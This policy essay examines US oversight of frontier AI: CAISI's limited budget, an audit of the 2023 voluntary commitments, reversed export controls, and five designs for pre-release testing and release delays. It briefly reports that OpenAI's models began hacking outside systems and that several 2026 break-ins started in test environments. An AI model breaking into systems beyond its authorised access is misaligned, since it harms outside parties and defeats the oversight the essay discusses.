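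By late October the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That month the company Scale published DualChem, a test that helps agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the center (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Partnerships like this can help a center with a small budget do more. This one also brings a conflict of interest, because Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025.

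The example of CAISI therefore partly supports the view that weak capacity holds back AI policy. A larger budget would let CAISI test more models and keep better staff, but it would not bring back the published reports or a permanent director. The administration could restore both at little cost if it wanted to.

### Whether companies kept their 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most detailed audit of the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had hired outsiders to red-team its models or offered rewards for reporting flaws. They looked for answers in what each of the 16 signers had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

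The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored 13 percent.

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Reporting what models can do | All 16 companies did so |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% average, or 84% among the eight companies that make such models |
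| Making it easy for outsiders to report flaws | 34% average, with eight companies at zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% average, with 11 companies at zero |
| Sharing information with the government | Only OpenAI and Anthropic qualified |

A company can score low because it didn't disclose what it did, even if it kept its promise. The companies had promised to publish information about their models' abilities and limits, but not about everything else they did. The score for protecting model weights is probably the least reliable, because describing security in detail may help a thief. Some signers also trained few models of their own and had little to protect. The scoring was generous on other items. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, even though its encrypted messaging makes abuse harder to detect.

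### What the promises changed

The audit measures whether companies did what they had promised, not whether they did it because of the promise. OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before signing. Google launched SynthID, a watermark for AI-generated images, in August 2023, only a month after signing, so most of the work must have been done earlier. Any company that wants customers would describe what its models can do anyway. These items raise the scores but are little evidence that the commitments changed what companies did.

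All 16 companies made much the same promises, yet their scores ranged from 13 to 83 percent, so most of the variation must come from differences between the companies. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent, though both groups had more than 15 months to act before the audit. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' businesses already fit the commitments better. If so, some of the promises the White House obtained were for work the companies were already doing.

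The promise to share information with the government is the one most likely to have had a real effect. OpenAI and Anthropic qualified because they had agreed to let the AI Safety Institute examine their models, which they would have had little reason to arrange if a government office had not asked. But the promise alone was clearly not enough, because the other 14 signers had also made it and did not qualify. The institute probably mattered more, because willing companies could send their models to people who knew how to test them.

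Wang and colleagues scored only signers, and only once, so they cannot separate the effect of the promise from the effects of competition, customer demand or fear of future regulation. A better study would compare signers with similar companies that did not sign, before and after July 2023.

### Early access and the September accord

Companies have given the government early access to some models, as the joint tests of 2024 show, but it is much less clear that the access changed anything. OpenAI and Anthropic released the models within months, and the public reports do not show that either company delayed a release because of a government finding. There is even less evidence for the June 2026 framework, because the government has not published its terms or a list of the models it has received.

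The September 2026 accord is too recent to judge. Its first deadline is December 31, and ABC News reported that the administration had not explained by early November how it would monitor the companies. Some of the promises will be easy to check, such as whether a company has an external auditor by the end of the year. That is an improvement on 2023, when companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams without defining what that required.

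Checking whether the auditor did the job well will be harder, because the accord does not require the company to publish the audit. In 2023 companies did best on promises that customers could see and, judging by what was public, worst on hidden security measures. Most of the controls in the new accord are also hidden from outsiders. One reason for optimism is that hiring an auditor would be new for some of the six companies, so it could be better evidence of a promise's effect than red-teaming was.

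Companies respond very differently when disobedience carries a penalty. It was clear without a 30-question audit whether Anthropic had complied with the export-control letter of June 2026.

### How long the measures lasted

In October 2024 an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, warned that executive orders lack resources and that the next president can reverse them on "day one" (CEPA). Three months later, Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. Some other measures lasted even less time, and others have lasted for years.

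| Measure | Start | What happened | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order on AI leadership | February 2019 | Biden left it in place | More than seven years |
| Yearly lists of agencies' AI uses | December 2020 | Congress wrote them into law in 2022 | Six years |
| AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | November 2023 | Renamed twice | Three years |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 30, 2023 | Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 | 448 days |
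| Biden's order on land for data centers | January 14, 2025 | Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025 | 190 days |
| Worldwide rule on AI chip exports | January 13, 2025 | Commerce dropped it on May 13, 2025 | 120 days |
| License requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | April 2025 | Trump agreed to allow sales in July 2025 | About three months |
| Export-control letter to Anthropic | June 12, 2026 | Commerce lifted it on June 30, 2026 | 18 days |

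The Biden administration issued the worldwide chip rule, known as the AI Diffusion Framework, in its last full week. The rule let eighteen close allies buy advanced chips with few limits, capped sales to most other countries, and continued to block most sales to China, Russia and others under arms embargoes. Biden's officials wanted to stop China from getting chips through third countries and to keep the largest data centers under friendly control. Nvidia and several governments objected that the caps would push buyers toward Chinese suppliers.

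On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. It did not have another worldwide system ready. Instead, it issued guidance that warned companies against using Huawei's advanced AI chips and against letting American chips reach China through intermediaries. Trump announced large AI deals with Gulf states the same week. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, saw these steps as the start of a shift from restricting American AI technology to promoting it abroad, which the Action Plan made official in July.

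Controls on sales to China changed just as quickly. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within earlier limits. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration agreed to let sales resume, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. By December Trump had approved sales of the more powerful H200.

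The Trump administration imposed the controls on the H20 and on Anthropic's models and then reversed them itself, so a change of president is not the only cause of reversals. Officials can usually issue export controls without public comment, which lets them drop the controls as quickly as they impose them. A statute that left officials the same discretion would not make policy more predictable.

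The measures that lasted mostly concern the government's own work and require little of companies. After Trump revoked Biden's order, the budget office issued two new memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, according to GAO, and kept the requirement for chief AI officers. The AI Safety Institute seemed less likely to survive. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) called it "effectively done for" after reports that the administration planned to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. It survived despite its weak legal position, probably because Trump's officials also wanted national security tests.

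The 2023 commitments also remained formally in place because Trump never canceled them. That doesn't show that companies are keeping them, since commitments can remain in place without anyone checking compliance.

Congress wrote only the requirement for yearly lists of AI uses into law. Agencies still have to write the lists, and about a month before Congress acted, most large agencies had not done so.

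## Ways to govern frontier AI when Congress is slow and agencies are thin

Anyone designing oversight of frontier models has to assume that Congress will seldom pass a law and that the government's testing office can afford only a few dozen staff. Five designs try to work within those limits, and they differ mainly in who tests a model and who can stop its release.

### Voluntary testing agreements

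Under the simplest design, which is already in use, a developer lets CAISI or the NSA examine a model before release, and either side can withdraw. This needs no new legal authority, and it suits the White House. At the signing of the September 2026 accord, Trump said that AI companies should police themselves, Mascellino reports. Developers also support outside testing in principle. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that everyone at the frontier agreed on it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

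The government needs testers who can find something the company missed, and it needs access to the model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that companies grant this access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time.

Voluntary testing fails when a company has something to hide or is in a hurry. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day Trump announced the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A testing agreement does not ensure that outsiders hear about such warnings.

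David Beier, a former adviser to Vice President Al Gore, argues in The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* that voluntary standards work only under a credible threat of regulation. Developers faced a threat in 2026, but it was unpredictable. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. OpenAI and Anthropic both considered the government's interventions excessive. If officials can follow a request with an export-control letter, a company cannot know the consequences of refusing.

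### An industry body under federal supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The industry funds it, and most brokerages must belong to it to do business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and can change them.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

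Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that even David Sacks, who usually opposes regulating technology, saw merit in it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan, with the SEC as supervisor. The administration then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that the effort had stalled. The September accord kept part of the idea. The companies agreed to meet and set standards, but without a federal supervisor.

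The order could not have created a body with FINRA's powers, because the SEC's authority over such bodies comes from securities law. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) concludes that a full version needs a statute but suggests a way to start without one. The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust law, then have the government buy AI only from companies that followed the agreement's standards. The exemption matters because antitrust law is the main legal limit on self-regulation, according to *Governing AI Without Agencies*. Chatbot subscribers are already suing developers over an alleged agreement to slow down.

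Under Thomas's plan, any developer with a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to join the rule-writing body. Only the supervising agency could change that threshold, because existing members might change it to suit themselves. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and each would need majority support from both groups. If the body was slow to write a needed rule, the agency could set a deadline and then write the rule itself. A levy on companies that sell computing power would pay for the work, so no single developer could threaten the budget.

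Thomas expects a good AI engineer to cost about $1 million a year. At that price, CAISI's whole budget would pay for only ten. An industry body could hire a hundred for $100 million, a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing.

Its main weakness is that it might be too lenient toward the companies that pay for it. Kahn reports that FINRA gained the power to label risky brokerages "restricted" but labeled none in the first year, although SLCG, a consulting firm, thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it may be inclined to find fault, but zero is still very low. A former FINRA enforcement chief said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules.

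Lawyers disagree about whether the design is constitutional. Thomas sees a major advantage in a board that the president could not fire, since *Trump v. Slaughter* ended that kind of job protection at federal agencies. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, objects to this independence in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*. Morgan argues that only properly appointed federal officers may enforce federal law, which would make FINRA itself unconstitutional.

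Closer federal supervision would make the body easier to defend in court but slower. A Cato Institute essay describes how this happened in finance. Congress gave the SEC more control over private regulators in 1975, and a federal appeals court has since found that FINRA probably cannot expel a brokerage through a fast-track process before the SEC reviews the case. The essay proposes several small evaluation bodies instead, each under an agency that knows the subject. The one for hacking would answer to CISA and the one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services, while CAISI would set minimum standards for both. This would probably improve the testing, but a general-purpose model would need several reviews, and developers might try to steer their models toward the easiest one.

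### Licensed private evaluators

Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield also proposed a system in which developers choose among competing regulators, introduced in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In the fuller version in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), the government sets a result to achieve, such as a low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. Private regulators work out how to achieve it and apply for a license, and every company in the industry must hire one of them. The government audits the regulators and can revoke their licenses.

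Elected officials would still decide how much risk is acceptable, and private firms would compete to find better technical methods. A firm that regulates banks, for example, might build software that automatically samples transactions and checks how the bank's AI handled them. Hadfield and Clark doubt that government agencies would develop such tools themselves. They also expect these firms to work in many countries, with a license from each. The FRONTIER Act would apply a version of this design to the largest AI developers.

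A statute would have to make companies hire an evaluator. The government could then have a smaller staff than if it tested every model itself, but the staff would still need to know enough to tell a good evaluator from a bad one.

That is very hard when the harm is rare. Suppose a careless evaluator has five clients, each with a 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance that none of them causes one in ten years is

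0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.61,

so the evaluator would probably have a perfect record after a decade. Its clients would also be happy, because it would seldom delay a release. Measuring results works for car accidents because there are enough of them to count. For frontier models, the government would need a substitute, such as hiding known flaws in a test model and seeing which evaluators find them.

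How evaluators are paid also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) models this market mathematically and warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior. Companies would learn to behave well whenever regulators were alert, and the regulators would then earn nothing for their effort. The paper recommends paying them by default and withholding the money if they miss something they should have caught. It also discusses whether AI companies might buy the evaluators. Meta's stake in Scale, CAISI's testing partner, suggests that this is realistic. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an evaluator that lost one as a customer might not survive.

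### A short statute with adjustable thresholds

Congress could instead pass one brief law that names the dangers, lets an agency require tests and delay releases, and leaves the technical definitions to the agency. Drug law already gives an agency a similar power. When chemists slightly alter a banned drug to get around the law, the Drug Enforcement Administration can ban the new version for two years without a vote in Congress, after 30 days' notice, while it prepares a permanent rule.

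Rules for frontier AI need similar flexibility. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train in 2026 would then take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2028, far below the threshold in most current proposals. An agency could lower the threshold or replace it with a test of the model's hacking ability. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that lawmakers allow for both kinds of change.

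Beier wants Congress to write detailed legislation and oversee how agencies apply it. That would be more democratic, but technical details go out of date quickly. A reasonable compromise is for Congress to define powers and procedures precisely and let the agency set the numbers. The law would have to explicitly authorize the agency to block a release, since courts are unlikely to infer that power from general language. Cato's essay adds that Congress should set deadlines for the agency's reviews, name the court that hears appeals, and decide whether a company can sell a model with temporary safeguards while it appeals.

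This design depends heavily on the agency's staff. Thomas doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn $1 million a year or exempt one agency from the usual rulemaking procedures, and therefore prefers a private body. Since *Slaughter*, a president could also push the agency to raise the threshold until it covered no models. Congress could guard against this by capping the threshold in law. But the hardest political problem would be passing that law, which would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

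### Emergency powers written in advance

Legislators who do not want a permanent AI regulator could give the president a temporary emergency power. The law would define what triggers the power, such as a finding by two agencies that a particular model could cause mass harm. It would also list what the president may do, such as suspend the model's release, and specify when the power ends.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 is a warning about how to write that last part. Under the act, an emergency lasts a year and the president can renew it. Congress could originally end one by a resolution that did not need the president's signature, but the Supreme Court struck down such arrangements in 1983, so Congress must now pass a law, which the president can veto. An emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

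A better rule is that the power ends unless Congress votes to continue it, so that gridlock limits the president instead of protecting the president's orders. Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a strict version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), in response to terrorism. A simple majority could extend an emergency for about two months, but later extensions would need 60 percent of the vote, then 70, then 80.

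Congress might let a necessary order lapse because members are in recess or cannot agree. The law could reduce this risk by guaranteeing a quick vote with no filibuster. It should also stop a president from declaring a new emergency on the same facts as soon as the old one ends. Emergency powers do not supply expert staff, however, so a president could stop a release within hours and still have nobody who can tell whether the company has fixed the problem.

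### An illustration of the five designs

In a hypothetical case, a developer's testers find before a planned release that a new model can break into software that runs many of the world's websites. The developer needs better safeguards on the model, and the software's maintainers need time to repair it.

The table assumes that each design has enough staff and, except for the voluntary agreement, a statute behind it. The two government designs require the company to report the danger within a day. The emergency law gives the president 30 days, and Congress can add 60.

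| | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary agreement** | Only the company has to know. No outsider can require a delay or check a fix. | CAISI and the NSA know if the company shared the model. They can check the fix but cannot require a delay. | The model may be on sale. Outside researchers can look for flaws, and officials can ask for changes. | An auditor may have checked the safeguards and told the board. Officials still cannot require a withdrawal. |
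| **Industry body** | The company's safety officer tells the body, which can hold back the model. | The supervising agency also knows. The body's examiners check the fix while the release waits. | The company can appeal to the board, the agency and then a court. Examiners check any new fix. | Other developers know, because the body has written a new rule. The body or the agency can suspend the model if the fix fails. |
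| **Licensed evaluator** | The evaluator knows and can withhold approval. | The government knows if the license requires the evaluator to report. The evaluator checks the fix. | The release waits, unless the company can switch to a more lenient evaluator. | The government audits the evaluator's work and can revoke its license. |
| **Short statute** | The agency knows and can order a delay. | Agency staff check the fix and can continue the delay. | A court may review the delay. Agency staff check any new fix. | Congress and the public have a report. The agency has adjusted its threshold to cover similar models. |
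| **Emergency powers** | The president and a few committees in Congress know. The president can stop the release. | The order ends unless Congress extends it. Testers borrowed from agencies check the fix. | The extension ends, and the company can release the model unless Congress votes again. | The public has a report. Officials have only their ordinary powers to delay the model or check it. |

Every governance design initially depends on someone inside the company reporting the problem. So a legal duty to report, with protection for employees who do, would be at least as valuable as the power to block a release. An evaluator working inside the company might also notice something managers preferred to keep quiet.

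Delaying a model's release would not remove all the danger, because the company might keep using it internally. Several of the break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026 began in test environments. Hassabis's proposal focuses on models about to go on sale, whereas Thomas would also test models that developers use only internally.

Another company might well release a model with similar abilities by the end of the year. Moonshot, a Chinese company, launched a model in July 2026 that rivaled more expensive American systems, according to Claims Journal. If anyone can download a model with these abilities, safeguards on the first developer's version will matter much less than whether website owners have repaired their software. The delay is useful mainly if maintainers hear about the flaws early and use the time to fix them. The clearinghouse that Trump ordered in June 2026 could help with this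 under any of the five designs.

### The risk of concentrated power

A president who can quickly stop a dangerous model can use the same power against a company that has annoyed the White House. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic during their contract dispute is a reason to take this risk seriously. So is the administration's decision, reported by Kahn, to replace Collin Burns, its first choice to run CAISI, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Developers will have trouble trusting a testing office's results if officials choose its head partly by their past employer.

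Favoritism would be harder to notice than punishment. Officials could finish one company's tests in 10 days, spend 60 days on its rival's, and give a technical reason for the difference. They could also choose friendly companies as the trusted partners that get early access to a model.

Some secrecy is necessary, but it makes both kinds of abuse easier. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that too much secrecy could turn it into an arm of the intelligence agencies without their usual protections. Officials could keep attack methods secret but publish the length of each delay, then publish the reason once maintainers have repaired the software. A congressional committee with access to the classified files could check whether officials had treated similar models alike.

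The designs differ in how much power they give the president. An industry board whose members the president cannot fire offers the most protection from presidential control, if courts allow it. Competing evaluators also spread power, though the agency that licenses them would answer to the president. A permanent agency would be under more direct presidential control, and emergency powers would give the president the most authority for the shortest time.

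People who fear a strong president may therefore prefer to give the government no new powers. The best reply is that officials facing a crisis will use whatever law they can find. Thomas argues that without a proper design, the government will keep improvising as it did in June and July 2026. With a narrower power than export controls, officials might have suspended only the most dangerous features of Anthropic's models.

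The 2008 financial crisis is a similar example. The Treasury had no specific authority to guarantee money market funds, where millions of people kept their savings, so it used a fund that Congress had created in 1934 to stabilize the dollar. The guarantee helped stop the panic, but Congress had not approved this use of the fund and within weeks barred the Treasury from doing it again.

However, presidents can stretch even powers that Congress drafted carefully. For example, Congress wrote the 1977 emergency law behind Trump's tariffs partly to restrain presidents. A new AI power would reduce improvisation only if it replaced the older powers. The FRONTIER Act's exclusive procedure would do this only in part, because officials could still use export law unless Congress amended that law too.
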